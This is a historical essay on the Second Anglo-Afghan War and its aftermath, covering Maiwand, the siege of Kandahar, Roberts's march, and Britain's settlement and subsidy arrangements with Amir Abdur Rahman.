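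Only a cavalry charge could have given the infantry time to re-form. Nuttall wrote that he ordered one and part of both regiments went forward, but that the men swerved away before they reached the enemy. Burrows added notes to Nuttall's report before it went up the chain of command. "No cavalry came near me," he wrote, though he had been at the rear of the retreating infantry.

### The last stand and the retreat

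The fugitives crossed the ravine into the gardens by the village. About 150 men from different units held a walled enclosure until Burrows saw that the Afghans were getting round them and ordered a retreat. Others fought on. An order in The London Gazette describes a last effort by men of the 66th to save their regimental colours. It also names an artillery major, an engineer and an officer of the Bombay Grenadiers who died beside them. Some of the Grenadiers officer's own men died with him.

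In the best-known version, the last eleven men of the 66th charged out of a garden and died facing the whole Afghan army. Primrose heard this from a colonel in Ayub's artillery, who, as an enemy, had little reason to invent it. But the colonel was describing the end of a chaotic fight, so the exact number is less certain than the stand itself. The casualty return in The London Gazette, compared with Burrows's statement of his force's strength, shows that at least one other regiment suffered on this scale.

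| Unit | Strength | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66th Foot | 516 | 286 | 55% |
| 1st Bombay Grenadiers | 648 | 366 | 56% |
| Jacob's Rifles | 625 | 238 | 38% |
| 3rd Light Cavalry | 316 | 27 | 9% |
| 3rd Sind Horse | 260 | 14 | 5% |
| Horse artillery | 146 | 14 | 10% |
| Sappers and Miners | 45 | 18 | 40% |

One staff officer and seven missing artillerymen bring the total to 971 dead or missing, about two in every five men in the brigade. Another 168 came back wounded. The low number of wounded suggests that few men who could not keep up survived. The same return lists 331 dead among the camp followers, the servants, drivers and stretcher-bearers who went with every Indian army. A separate count of the transport staff adds 455 dead or missing. Afghan losses are unknown, though FIBIS puts them at about 3,000.

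Kandahar was 45 miles away, and the survivors had little water. The Afghan army stopped its pursuit after three or four miles, according to the Commander-in-Chief's comments in The London Gazette, and he thought that the brigade's flight without rest had increased its losses. After daylight, villagers along the road fired on the column. The artillerymen brought in the four remaining horse artillery guns, carrying wounded men on them, but abandoned five of the smooth-bores as the teams gave out. A small force from Kandahar under Brigadier-General Brooke met the column at a river crossing and cleared the rest of the road.

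### The legend of Malalai

Afghans remember Maiwand above all for Malalai, a young woman said to have come to the field to help the wounded. When the Afghan attack faltered, the story goes, she raised her veil as a banner, recited a verse that shamed the men into going forward, and died in the fighting. Many Afghan schools are named after her.

Neither Burrows nor Nuttall mentions a woman among the attackers. This is only weak evidence against the story of Malalai, since they were looking through dust at a charging crowd and would not have known anyone's name. A bigger problem is that the written versions seem to date from the twentieth century. FIBIS lists Malalai as a commander alongside Ayub, which goes beyond even the usual legend. One Afghan advance did fail before a later one succeeded, and women may well have carried water to the fighters, but there is no good contemporary evidence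 that one of them turned the battle.

### The siege of Kandahar

The first fugitives to reach Kandahar reported that Ayub had annihilated the whole brigade, and Primrose believed them. On 28 July he abandoned the cantonments outside the city and shut about 5,000 soldiers, more than 400 of them sick, inside the walls. His men moved so quickly that they left valuable stores and engineering tools behind. The British expelled the city's Afghan inhabitants, who numbered around 12,000. Ayub did not surround the city completely until 6 August. The Commander-in-Chief criticised the haste of the move, although the cantonments had no water supply of their own and the enemy could have fired into them from nearby hills.

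Kandahar had about three and a half miles of thick mud wall, averaging 30 feet high. The garrison added barbed or tangled wire, cleared the houses that stood against the wall, and soon had little to fear from an assault. Its worst day came on 16 August, when Primrose sent 1,556 men to attack Deh Khwaja, a village opposite the eastern gates from which Afghan guns had been firing. The infantry fought their way in, but Brooke decided he could not hold the village. The Afghans reoccupied it as the columns withdrew and fired on them in the open. The attacking force lost 106 dead, including Brooke, and 117 wounded.

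Ayub never stormed the walls. On 23 August he quarrelled with the ghazis over whether to try, after hearing that a British force was at Kalat-i-Ghilzai, on the road from Kabul, and that Abdur Rahman was now amir. The next day he broke camp and moved a few miles north-west, behind a ridge in the Arghandab valley.

### From Kabul to Kandahar

News of Maiwand reached Kabul by telegraph on 28 July. Stewart, who commanded there, recommended sending a relief force under Roberts, and let him choose the best troops and animals from the whole army. The Government of India agreed on 3 August. A second relief force under General Phayre was to come from the south through Quetta, but first it had to collect troops and transport.

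Roberts left on 8 August with 9,987 soldiers, 2,836 of them British and the rest Indian. At least 7,000 followers and some 8,000 mules, ponies and donkeys went with them. Ayub had heavier artillery, but Roberts took only light mountain guns that mules could carry, because wheeled guns would have slowed him down and kept him on the main road. A British private could bring 24 pounds of kit and an Indian soldier 20. Some of the Indian regiments had been away from home for two years. Roberts's chief of staff later admitted that they did not welcome the march, and that several commanding officers had asked for their regiments to be left out.

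The column carried tea, sugar and salt for thirty days but flour for only five, so it had to find most of its food on the way. Its officers opened a market in each brigade's camp and bought grain and sheep from local people. Fuel was so scarce that they bought houses and burned the roof timbers. According to British accounts, the villagers mostly sold willingly. At one stop, however, they held back supplies, saying that ghazis had already robbed them, and Roberts's men seized camels from a nomad camp.

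The troops started before dawn, at half past two in the later stages, and halted for ten minutes in every hour. The temperature ranged from near freezing at night to 110°F by day. They covered the 136 miles from Ghazni to Kalat-i-Ghilzai in eight days, or 17 miles a day. There Roberts learned that Kandahar had enough food, so he rested for a day and then slowed the pace so that his men would arrive fit to fight. By 28 August he was at Robat, 19 miles from the city, having marched 280 miles in twenty days, an average of 14 miles a day including the halt. He entered Kandahar on 31 August after about 300 miles, though other measurements put the route at up to 320.

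Few men died on the way. Roberts reported that eleven soldiers and followers had died by Kalat-i-Ghilzai and that nine were missing, whom he presumed murdered. Many more suffered from exhaustion, sore feet and fever, and 940 men went into hospital on arrival at Kandahar. Roberts himself had a fever and travelled part of the way in a litter.

Hardly anyone attacked the column, and Abdur Rahman deserves some of the credit. The British openly asked him for help in obtaining supplies, and he later wrote that he had sent officials with Roberts to keep the tribes from interfering. He had already asked resistance leaders for similar restraint in May, when, as Kakar recounts, he told them to keep their men armed but "passive and stationary" while he negotiated. He had little to lose by letting a foreign army go and destroy Ayub, his chief rival, and in June he had promised Griffin that if Ayub turned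 against him, he would inform the British and act with them.

But it is hard to say how much Abdur Rahman's help mattered. Roberts prepared to manage without it, and few villages would have chosen to fight 10,000 soldiers who were paying for their food. Stewart had also beaten the tribes near Ghazni only four months earlier. Abdur Rahman probably helped most by stopping the resistance leaders from gathering another army there, because Roberts' column had five days' flour and could not have waited long if an army had blocked its way.

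### The battle of 1 September

Ayub had about 13,000 men behind the ridge between Kandahar and the Arghandab valley, and guns at the Baba Wali pass, the direct way through. Roberts sent out a reconnaissance on the afternoon he arrived. It met strong resistance near the village of Pir Paimal, at the south-western end of the ridge, but Roberts learned enough to plan his attack. He would threaten the pass and send his main force round the end of the ridge, while cavalry rode wide to the west to cut off Ayub's retreat.

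The guns opened fire soon after nine the next morning. Two brigades, with Scottish Highlanders, Gurkhas and Sikhs in front, first had to clear two fortified villages and the walled orchards between them, where much of the hardest fighting took place. They then turned the end of the ridge and, as Roberts reported in The London Gazette, held Pir Paimal soon after noon. Ayub's men made another stand behind it, which the Highlanders broke with a bayonet charge. The British reached his main camp at about one o'clock and found it empty. Their cavalry had failed to cut off his retreat, and Ayub escaped towards Herat.

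Ayub left all his artillery behind, including the two guns that Maclaine had lost at Maiwand. Maclaine had been Ayub's prisoner since the retreat, and the British found his body near Ayub's tent. Figures for the British and Indian dead range from about 40 to 100, and somewhat more than 200 were wounded. The Afghans lost about 1,000 killed. Ayub's army had destroyed a brigade of 2,500 men in hostile country, but it could not hold a strong position for a day against the main British field force.

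Roberts's victory did not keep the Wali in power, since his own soldiers had refused to fight another Afghan prince for him. The official narrative in Qatar Digital Library concludes that he could not have survived as ruler without British troops, and that the government could not keep them there indefinitely. He retired to India on a pension, and the British handed Kandahar to Abdur Rahman's governor the following April. Phayre's march from the Quetta side suggests how slowly help from India would have reached the Wali. Phayre did not expect to arrive until about 8 September, a week after the battle. Roberts got there first only because Britain still had an army at Kabul, and Stewart was already taking the rest of it home.

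## The bargain with Abdur Rahman, 1880–83

Stewart could leave Kabul in August 1880 because the British had found a ruler to take it over, Abdur Rahman. After eleven years on a Russian pension, he had come home with Russian encouragement and some Russian weapons and money. The British had gone to war after Sher Ali received a Russian envoy, yet less than two years later they gave his capital to a man who told their messenger that he had eaten Russia's salt. Lytton accepted the risk partly because, under his plan for Afghanistan, the ruler of Kabul would no longer matter much.

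### Dividing the country

Lytton planned to break up Afghanistan. Britain would hold Kandahar through a dependent ruler, Persia would take Herat, and Kabul would go to any acceptable Afghan who could keep order there. Toriya quotes the official defence that the union of the provinces under Dost Mohammad and Sher Ali had been only "a temporary, and to some degree an accidental, phase". This defence had some merit, since Dost Mohammad's half-brothers had ruled Kandahar independently for much of the first half of the century, and he took Herat only in the last year of his life. But Abdur Rahman and the Afghans fighting the British in 1880 wanted one kingdom.

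The British chose Sher Ali Khan, a cousin of the late amir and already the governor of Kandahar city, to rule Kandahar. He accepted provisionally in November 1879, and on 11 May 1880 they publicly installed him as Wali, with the right to pass the province to his heirs. He could strike coins and have his name read in Friday prayers, as a sovereign would. He was to run internal affairs while a British political officer controlled his foreign relations. The British gave him weapons and a subsidy, which he used to raise about 5,000 infantry and 1,500 horsemen.

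Lytton reported that the Wali was "well able to hold his own and entirely subject to our control", but it proved hard to be both. According to Kakar, landowners near the city refused to pay him revenue on the day of his investiture, the mullas declared him an infidel, and his brother advised him to oppose the British. The Wali asked for British troops to stay, and the Government of India promised him a garrison for as long as he needed one.

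The Persian part of the plan never got beyond talks. Russian newspapers suggested invading Persia if the Shah took Herat, and Lord Salisbury, the British foreign secretary, would not promise him material help against a Russian attack. The India Council, which advised ministers in London, objected that Persian control of Herat would increase Russian influence there. Ayub kept the city, and the Government of India eventually agreed to let the next ruler of Kabul take it if he could.

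### Looking for a ruler

Griffin reached Kabul on 19 March 1880 with orders to recognise any ruler the Afghans would empower, except Yaqub. Lytton also ruled out Yaqub's young son Musa Jan, reasoning that men with no hereditary claim would put up with the new arrangements more easily. But the men willing to do so had few followers. Hardly anyone expected Wali Muhammad, whom Roberts had put in charge of the city, to last a day without the British army. Muhammad Hashim, a rich cousin of Yaqub, probably had the strongest party in Kabul, but the resistance leaders did not trust him.

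Those leaders offered their own terms. In a letter of 9 April, 202 elders asked for Yaqub's return, the withdrawal of British troops, a Muslim as British agent, and the restoration of the whole kingdom. In return they guaranteed Yaqub's lasting friendship. Griffin turned them down at a public audience four days later. Kakar considers this a missed opportunity, with some justification, since within about a year the British had withdrawn, settled for a Muslim agent and given Kandahar back to Kabul. But the elders had not offered control of foreign relations or the frontier districts, and Yaqub had already failed once to keep a similar promise.

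Abdur Rahman suited Lytton because, like Lytton, he wanted Sher Ali's family off the throne. The Russians had kept him in reserve without doing much for him. The historian Percy Sykes quotes an 1870 letter in which von Kaufman told Sher Ali that Abdur Rahman had the tsar's hospitality but must not count on Russian help in the family quarrel. The Russians refused to let him go home while Sher Ali and then Yaqub reigned, but urged him to leave after the British deported Yaqub. By Abdur Rahman's account, an official told him, "If you fail it does not matter much", since he could always come back to his allowance.

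Kakar suggests that the Russians hoped for a small dependent state north of the Hindu Kush, though he had no Russian documents to confirm it. Archibald Forbes, a war correspondent and historian of the Afghan wars, says in his chapter *The Ameer Abdurrahman* that the Russians lent Abdur Rahman a modest supply of arms and money, which he promised to repay if he succeeded. Forbes called the British choice of Abdur Rahman "perhaps the greatest leap in the dark on record".

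Abdur Rahman had an army before the British made him any offer. He left Tashkent with about a hundred horsemen and crossed the Oxus in February 1880. By late March the Afghan regiments in the north had joined him, and he held every northern province except the district of Maimana. Unlike the Wali of Kandahar, who owed his position to the British, Abdur Rahman would have been a power in the country whatever they did.

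The British knew little else about Abdur Rahman. When Lytton proposed him, Cranbrook asked, "But where is he, and how do you propose to know his wishes?" British officers had been trying to find out by questioning his mother in Kandahar and his sister in Kabul.

### Four months of letters

On 2 April Griffin sent a servant of Abdur Rahman's family north with a friendly enquiry. Abdur Rahman received him in front of some 7,000 people, because he thought that hiding his dealings with the British from his soldiers and elders would ruin him. In his reply of 15 April he asked that Afghanistan live in peace "under the honourable protection of the two Powers", meaning Britain and Russia.

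Lyall set out the Government of India's position in a letter that Roberts prints in his memoir. The government refused to discuss joint protection or to share its influence in Afghanistan with anyone. No part of Kandahar province would "ever be restored to the Kabul Power". Apart from that, Abdur Rahman could have Kabul unconditionally, and would not even have to accept a British agent. Lyall explained that since Cavagnari's murder the government no longer based its policy on "the gratitude, the good faith, the assumed self-interest" of an Afghan prince. It now relied on its positions at Kandahar and Kurram, which had made Kabul much less important to India.

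By that reasoning, an amir with Russian friends was a tolerable risk as long as the British kept Kandahar. Within a year they had given it up and were again relying on the self-interest of an Afghan prince.

Gladstone's Liberals took office at the end of April. Hartington wanted to evacuate promptly and give the new amir as little direct help as possible. Ripon replaced Lytton as Viceroy on 8 June. Kakar warns against overstating the effect of the change of government, since Lytton had already decided to leave northern Afghanistan by October and chosen Abdur Rahman. It mattered more later, when the British had to decide what to do with Kandahar.

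Abdur Rahman meanwhile wrote hundreds of letters, each tailored to its reader. He told the people of Kohistan, north of Kabul, to be ready to fight for their faith. He wrote of talking matters over with the English in letters to relatives in the capital, whose post the British were likely to open. He let Yaqub's supporters believe that he might bring Yaqub back. He was more direct with Griffin's second mission in May, asking whether Kandahar would be his, whether a European envoy would stay, which of Britain's enemies he would have to fight, and what he and his countrymen would get in return.

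The letters alarmed Griffin, who read many of them. In May he thought a few lakhs spread among the northern troops and the Uzbeks could expel Abdur Rahman, and early in June he called him a "Russian nominee". He and Stewart twice recommended breaking off the talks, but Ripon refused both times. Roberts also advised against dropping Abdur Rahman merely because he "was not running quite straight".

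On 14 June Griffin sent Abdur Rahman the full terms and gave him four days to answer. The ruler of Kabul could have no political relations with any foreign power except Britain. In return, Britain would help him against unprovoked aggression if he followed its advice on external relations. Kandahar and the districts taken at Gandamak were not open to discussion. The British would not interfere in his internal government or insist on an English resident, though they might station a Muslim agent at Kabul by agreement.

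Abdur Rahman accepted on 22 June, but in words that could be read as a claim to Kandahar. He wrote of the boundaries settled by treaty with his grandfather, Dost Mohammad, "these you granted me". Dost Mohammad had made two treaties with the British, and he held Kandahar by the time of the second. Griffin wrote again on 2 July, telling Abdur Rahman to come at once and accept the loss of Kandahar. The Spectator complained the next day that Abdur Rahman had "diplomatised about Candahar" and reported great distrust at Simla, the Government of India's summer capital. Abdur Rahman agreed to Griffin's terms on 6 July.

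Kakar attributes this flexibility to the threat from Ayub, who had left Herat for Kandahar on 9 June. If Ayub arrived first and made his own terms with the departing British, Abdur Rahman might get nothing. The timing fits, but Kakar has to assume that Abdur Rahman knew of Ayub's march.

Abdur Rahman still needed the support of the men who had besieged Roberts. Griffin wrote to Mushk-i Alam, the old religious leader from Ghazni, promising that the British had no wish to take the country. Mushk-i Alam then persuaded several other leaders to accept whomever the British chose. They disliked Abdur Rahman but wanted the foreigners to leave. Chiefs gathered at Charikar, north of Kabul, proclaimed him amir on 20 July. On 22 July Stewart and Griffin recognised him as amir of Kabul at a durbar where representatives stood in for him.

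The British had settled on Abdur Rahman five days before Maiwand, and the defeat only put them in a greater hurry to complete the arrangement.

### A letter instead of a treaty

Griffin met the new amir at Zimma, about 15 miles north of Kabul, on 31 July and 1 August. They talked for more than six hours. The amir asked for money, arms and a formal treaty, and said he had no desire for Kandahar or Herat. He also told Griffin that the Russians had kept him "more as a prisoner than as a free agent", although he had spoken of them differently in April. He got some of the money and arms he wanted, but Griffin gave him a letter instead of a treaty.

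J. K. Cross, the Under-Secretary of State for India, read out Griffin's letter in the Commons in April 1885, and the text is in Hansard. Cross dated it 1 August 1880. Other sources date it to July, a small difference since the conference began on 31 July. Griffin reasoned that because Britain admitted no right of interference by foreign powers in Afghanistan, and Russia and Persia had both promised not to interfere, it was "plain" that the amir could have "no political relations with any foreign Power except with the British Government".

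The premise was weaker than Griffin made it sound. Kakar points out that Russia had only an understanding with Britain about Afghanistan, and that Russian newspapers, giving the official view, had declared it void in August 1879 because of the Treaty of Gandamak.

Griffin also promised help if foreign interference led to "unprovoked aggression" on the amir's dominions. The British would give it "to such extent and in such manner" as they thought necessary, provided that he followed their advice on external relations "unreservedly". They would therefore decide whether he had provoked the attack, whether he had been obedient enough to deserve help, and whether to send an army or only a few rifles. These reservations probably grew during the negotiation, since neither Kakar nor Toriya mentions the phrase about extent and manner, or the word "unreservedly", when summarising the June terms.

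The omissions in Griffin's letter also gave the amir some protection. Unlike the Treaty of Gandamak, the letter gave the British no right to send officers into Afghanistan, and their only stated remedy if the amir ignored their advice was to refuse him help. But according to the official narrative in Qatar Digital Library, both sides understood that the districts assigned to Britain at Gandamak were no longer part of Afghanistan and that the British would keep control of the passes.

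British officials did not treat the Treaty of Gandamak as the source of their control over Afghan foreign policy, although many accounts, including Toriya's, trace that control, which lasted until 1919, to the treaty. In his letter of April 1880, Lyall wrote that Cavagnari's murder had "dissolved" the treaty, but he insisted on keeping the districts it had assigned to Britain. When a member of the Commons asked in 1885 which documents contained the pledge to the amir, Cross made no mention of Gandamak and cited Griffin's letter and two from the Viceroy, dated 22 February and 16 June 1883, which repeated the pledge in the same terms.

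Lytton's government had made its promises at Gandamak to an amir and his successors, but Griffin addressed his pledge only to Abdur Rahman. In August 1880 the amir's dominions did not include Kandahar or Herat. He held both by the time the Viceroy repeated the pledge in 1883, so the same wording now committed Britain, on its own terms, to help defend a much longer frontier.

### The first payments

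Roberts records that the Government of India had meant to spend little. In July it authorized Stewart to give the amir at most ten lakhs of rupees and enough guns to hold Kabul. Stewart was to make clear that there would be no regular subsidy or continuous supply of arms or money, and that after taking possession of the city the amir would have to depend on his own resources.

In a letter of 11 December 1880, the amir claimed that the British had promised him a million pounds, nominally 100 lakhs of rupees. According to Hansard, Hartington told the Commons in March 1882 that the claim had no foundation. Griffin had promised between 19 and 20 lakhs, about a fifth as much, and the amir had received 19½ lakhs in 1880. Hartington saw no reason to think that the amir was still pressing the claim.

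Nearly half of the money Griffin promised came from Yaqub's treasury at Kabul, where the British had found 9½ lakhs. By March 1882 the British had paid Abdur Rahman a total of about 41½ lakhs, or almost seven years of the subsidy promised to Yaqub. Most of the increase came from the decision to give him Kandahar. He had also received more rifles and artillery.

### Giving up Kandahar

Maiwand ended the separate state of Kandahar. The Wali refused to take charge of the province again and asked to settle in Karachi with his family. He left in December 1880 on a British pension. The Government of India had sent Lyall to Kandahar that autumn. He found that the Durranis, the province's leading tribe, firmly opposed British occupation, whether through a nominee or directly through British officers.

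Most of the Viceroy's council still wanted to keep Kandahar province. The Commander-in-Chief, General Haines, argued that it was the one point from which Russia could deliver a serious attack on India. Only Evelyn Baring, the finance member, favoured withdrawal. The Viceroy, Ripon, thought holding Pishin and Sibi would be enough, and the Liberal cabinet would have given those up as well. On 20 January 1881 the British decided to offer Kandahar to the amir.

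The amir had spent the previous spring trying to get Kandahar, but now he hesitated. Ayub was the most popular candidate in the south, and the amir was unpopular in Kabul, mainly because of his supposed friendship with the British. He wrote that he did "not know why and wherefore" the British were leaving so soon. Kakar thinks that his fears were real but that he exaggerated them to get more help.

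If so, it worked, for by 20 April the Government of India had given or promised Abdur Rahman another 20 lakhs, five of them from the treasury at Kandahar, along with a temporary allowance of 50,000 rupees a month. According to Hansard, Hartington had described the offer to the Commons as "a limited material help". But Ripon put off meeting the amir in person because people would take it as a public sign that Britain had adopted his cause.

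The government did not make withdrawal conditional on the amir's success. According to Hansard, Hartington said on 4 March that a permanent and peaceful settlement in southern Afghanistan was not "an indispensable preliminary" to withdrawal. On 16 April the amir's officials, led by his young cousin as governor, took over Kandahar with 4,000 men and eight guns. The last British troops left Afghanistan soon afterwards.

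### Ayub's return

Ayub had first asked the British for Kandahar, approaching St John, their political officer there, in November 1880 and sending envoys early in 1881. In March the envoys learned that the province was going to the amir. Ayub marched from Herat again that July. On the 20th, near Girishk, his army of just over 5,000 beat a slightly larger force of the amir's, part of which turned on the rest during the battle. He occupied Kandahar within days.

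In August an MP asked Hartington about a report in The Times that the amir had begged the British to hold the city for another year. According to Hansard, Hartington replied that he had no information about the envoy said to have brought the message.

Ayub then stopped at Kandahar, although the amir's position in Kabul was reportedly critical. He stopped partly because he did not know what the British at Quetta would do if he marched on and left the city behind. He wrote to St John asking for friendship. St John drafted a reply stating that Britain would not interfere at Kandahar, but in the version sent on 10 August he told Ayub only that he had "no instructions". Kakar calls this reply vague and ominous. It committed the British to nothing and may well have helped the amir.

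The amir left Kabul on 11 August and spent freely on the road. He fed everyone who joined him, gave elders and mullas money and coats, and excused villages from paying revenue in return for supplies. Many Ghilzais, the tribe that had supported Sher Ali's family, came over to him. He had less success with the mullas. About 400 declared Ayub a rebel, but those at Kandahar denounced the amir as an infidel's nominee.

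The armies met outside the city on 22 September, with perhaps 14,000 men on the amir's side and 17,000 on Ayub's. Ayub was doing well until his regiments from Kabul and Herat opened fire on his Kandahari troops from behind. Another of the amir's forces took Herat on 2 October, while Ayub was on his way back there, and he fled to Persia. He escaped in 1887, failed to re-enter Afghanistan, and surrendered to the British, who paid him a pension in India for the rest of his life.

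No British soldier took part in this campaign. Kakar concludes that British money and arms let the amir expel Ayub easily. That may be too strong, because the amir had already received most of the money and many of the arms when he lost Kandahar in July, and his success in September also depended on Ayub's hesitation and a mutiny during the battle. Still, he could hardly have fed his army and paid his way through Ghilzai country without a full treasury.

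### Promises to the eastern chiefs

Griffin had made promises to other Afghans as well. Sayyed Mahmud, the ruler of Kunar, near Jalalabad, had discouraged his people from joining the holy war. Griffin assured him that he would not suffer for taking the British side. He gave a similar guarantee, which he called "absolute", to Akbar Khan of Lalpura, on the road to the Khyber.

The amir wanted revenue and obedience from both. When he moved against Sayyed Mahmud, the Government of India wrote letters on the chief's behalf but would not go further. Ripon argued that active support would violate the amir's territory and amount "practically to an act of war". The amir's general drove Sayyed Mahmud out in November 1882, and the chief eventually settled in India on 2,000 rupees a month.

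Toriya sees more British interference than this suggests. He argues that Akbar Khan, the Khan of Lalpura, kept his autonomy because of his British connections and that the amir needed British permission to attack such chiefs. The connections were real, but Kakar's account shows that they did not protect Akbar Khan in 1882, when the amir took half of his tolls and put a garrison on his road. Akbar Khan asked the British to intervene, and they told him to comply with the amir's orders.

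### Twelve lakhs a year

In 1883 the Government of India stopped expecting the amir to live on his own resources and granted him twelve lakhs of rupees a year (nominally £120,000), twice what Lytton had promised Yaqub. It later increased the sum.

Ministers explained the grant in almost identical words in both houses of Parliament that August. Lord Kimberley, now Secretary of State for India, told the Lords that the money was "personal to the Ameer", to help him with his present difficulties in managing his state, and was for paying his troops and other measures to defend his territories. According to Hansard, he added that there was no treaty and no engagement about commerce. When Earl Stanhope asked whether the subsidy had no conditions, Kimberley replied that he had already given a precise answer.

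Joseph Cowen, a Liberal MP, pressed the point in the Commons four days later. He said that earlier amirs had accepted terms in return for their subsidies, such as a resident at Kabul, agents on the frontier or British control of their foreign policy, and asked whether the government had obtained anything similar. "No such conditions have been imposed upon the Ameer", Cross answered, according to Hansard. He added that the grant did not include arms or ammunition.

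The answer was technically correct but rather misleading. Only two months earlier, the Viceroy had repeated to the amir that Britain would protect him if he followed its advice unreservedly. That condition applied to the protection, so ministers could truthfully say that they had attached none to the money. But the amir paid his army with British rupees, and he knew without a written condition that he might lose them if he quarrelled with Britain. The grant was also personal to him, so the Government of India would be free to bargain again with his successor.

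## The case that paying the amir worked better than occupying Afghanistan

In July 1883, a month before ministers explained the new grant to Parliament, The Spectator reported that the amir would receive it "so long as he conducts himself on principles approved by the British Government". The magazine welcomed the grant as a return to the policy it believed had worked with Dost Mohammad, who had received the same lakh of rupees a month in 1857 and 1858. In its view, the money gave Britain control of the amir's external relations for a tenth of the cost of even a small army at Quetta.

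In 1881, supporters of this policy argued mainly that British troops should leave Afghanistan. They claimed that a regular payment could replace a garrison only later, once the government had given up hope that the amir could live on his own revenue.

### The Liberal case for withdrawal

Lawrence's policy, which the Liberals claimed to be reviving, had never been simply to stay out of Afghanistan. In March 1881 Sir Stafford Northcote, who had been Secretary of State for India when Lawrence was Viceroy, read one of Lawrence's private letters to the Commons. Lawrence wrote, as Hansard's *Resolution adjourned debate* records, that the British let the Afghan factions "fight out their own battles with their own resources", but that if Sher Ali, who then held only Herat, called in Russia and Persia, the British would have to help his rivals at Kabul. Northcote, a Conservative, meant the letter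 to embarrass the government. It also shows that Lawrence, who had once opposed paying amirs at all, had come to see aid as a way of keeping other powers out.

When London pressed Northbrook in 1875 and 1876 to place British officers in Afghanistan, his government answered that Sher Ali's objections were not a sign of disloyalty. By Adye's account, it advised patience and conciliation. On this view, an amir who refused a British resident might still be a good ally. Hartington told the Commons in 1881 that the pledge to Abdur Rahman was in substance the one Northbrook had offered Sher Ali in 1873, and that no British government could fairly offer more.

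Hartington made the fullest case for leaving Kandahar. The Conservatives wanted to keep the city as a base for British influence. He replied that British influence reached no further than "the precise spot where we can stand", and that even there the Afghans hated the British. He argued that occupation united the tribes as nothing else could, and gave them a reason to ask Russia for help. He cited Maiwand, the attack on Stewart near Ghazni, and the rising of December 1879, which had gathered around Kabul with scarcely a day's warning. Maiwand fits the argument less well, because Ayub's regular troops and artillery did much of the damage there. But Adye, looking back in the 1890s, came to the same conclusion about the war as a whole. At its close Britain had more than 70,000 men in Afghanistan or in reserve on the border, and they held only the ground within range of their guns.

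Hartington also thought a garrison at Kandahar could not remain only a garrison. By Stewart's estimate, the province was a fifth larger than England and Wales. British troops held the city, some land around it and the road to India. Nobody governed the rest. If the British stayed, they would have to hand the outlying districts to neighbouring states or administer them. Hartington expected raids, punitive expeditions and constant quarrels, until the government annexed the whole country out of "sheer weariness of spirit".

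He preferred to rely on the Afghans' attachment to their independence, which he called the best protection India could have against an invader. If Russia attacked, British troops could return to Kandahar as defenders. Earlier that month, Viscount Enfield, speaking for the government in the Lords, had supported this view with an Afghan minister's advice. According to Hansard, he read a letter in which Sir Douglas Forsyth recalled his talks with Nur Muhammad, the minister whom Sher Ali had sent to Peshawar in 1877. Nur Muhammad had said that the Afghans could defend their hills but could not face a European army in the plains, and would welcome British help if the Russians came by way of Herat. But the British would have to leave Kandahar as soon as the Russians had gone, or there would be "perpetual warfare". Forsyth was quoting from memory a man who had died four years earlier, but the advice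 matches what Afghan negotiators asked for in 1880 and is rare evidence of how an Afghan minister judged Britain and Russia.

Some of the government's opponents conceded part of the argument. Roberts wanted to keep Kandahar but thought the less the Afghans saw of the British, the less they would dislike them. Hartington quoted an 1878 memorandum in which Lytton had written that occupying the city would not strengthen the frontier. Lytton had added that Britain could never let a rival have the city and might have to occupy it for political or special military reasons, so he had contradicted himself less than Hartington implied.

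The government won by 336 votes to 216. The motion had condemned withdrawal only "in the present critical state of affairs", and Northcote complained that Hartington had answered a different question. The critics had reason to object to the timing. Northcote predicted that Ayub and the amir would fight as soon as the British left, and they did within months. He also predicted that the loser would turn to Russia, but Ayub lost and fled to Persia.

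### How a subsidy gives influence

An amir short of coin had to rely on levies, whose first loyalty was to the chiefs who brought them. The Spectator believed that he could get enough coin only from the British. With it he could maintain some artillery and a standing force that depended on him alone, and put down a revolt before it spread. He could also buy the lasting support of one or two great nobles with a small part of the money, since they were as short of coin as he was.

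An amir who had built such an army had to go on paying it. Yaqub's unpaid regiments had destroyed the British residency in 1879, which ended his reign. The subsidy therefore made the amir safer from his subjects but more dependent on the British. The Spectator pointed out that it was paid monthly, which meant that the Government of India could cut off his most essential revenue at a month's notice. If he had been paid yearly, he might have started a quarrel with most of a year's pay for his troops already in hand.

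This threat would have had little force if another power had been ready to replace the money. Abdur Rahman had once received a Russian pension and knew he could ask Russia again. He had promised to have no political relations with other powers, however, and a payment large enough to keep an army would have been hard to hide. The British also relied on deterring Russia directly. Hartington told the Commons that Russia knew any interference in Afghanistan would end its friendly relations with Britain, and that Britain would choose for itself whether to respond in Europe or in Asia. Paying the amir therefore still depended on Britain's army and navy, even with none of their men in Afghanistan.

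The British asked for very little in return for the protection and the money. Lord Lansdowne had been Viceroy in 1893, when the subsidy rose to eighteen lakhs, and was foreign secretary in 1905, when Abdur Rahman's son Habibullah renewed the arrangement. He told the Lords that year that it had three essential points (Hansard, 1905). The British kept out of Afghanistan's internal affairs, accepted a limited duty to help against unprovoked aggression, and guided its foreign relations. He preferred a less satisfactory arrangement that the amir accepted willingly to a better one forced on him. Ripon, by then in opposition, agreed. He advised the House not to ask the amir for "that which past history shows he cannot and will not give", meaning a European resident, British railways and British officers to drill the Afghan army. Any of these, he said, might make the Afghans look elsewhere for help,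 as they had before the war.

Foreign policy was fairly easy for an amir to concede, because his subjects were much less likely to notice whether he corresponded with St Petersburg than to notice a British officer and escort in Kabul. He kept his taxes, his courts and his army, so he had less to gain from breaking the agreement. Roberts's occupying force had needed to obtain fodder, police the city and carry out executions, all of which made enemies for the British. After 1881 there was no garrison, and Afghans with grievances about taxes or punishments had to take them to the amir.

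But The Spectator was too confident when it wrote that the amir would never do anything that would stop his supply of coin. Cutting off the money would have weakened his army, and the British were paying for that army because they wanted a state strong enough to stand between India and Russia. An intelligent amir could work out that they would hesitate to stop paying. The threat was believable in a major quarrel, such as one over an Afghan treaty with Russia, but much less so in a dispute about trade or the treatment of a frontier tribe.

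### The cost comparison

The amir received twelve lakhs of rupees a year from 1883 and eighteen from 1893. In 1916 the Government of India added two lakhs in recognition of Habibullah's wartime neutrality. According to the official narrative in the Qatar Digital Library, this brought the total to twenty and a half lakhs, so the subsidy must have already risen by half a lakh between 1893 and 1916.

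Converting these sums into sterling is harder, because the rupee was a silver coin and silver was losing value against gold. A rupee was worth two shillings, or 24 old pence (24d.), in 1872. Hartington used 20d. for the war accounts in 1881. Hansard records a minister telling the Commons that the average for 1887–88 was 16.9d., and by 1893 the rupee was worth less than 15d. The yearly averages in Hansard's *India council drafts* show it falling to 13.1d. in 1894–95 and recovering to 15.4d. in 1897–98. It then stayed close to 16d., the rate the government had chosen, until late in the First World War.

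The table uses financial years and an assumed average of 17½d. for the first decade. It counts the whole of 1893–94 at the higher subsidy rate.

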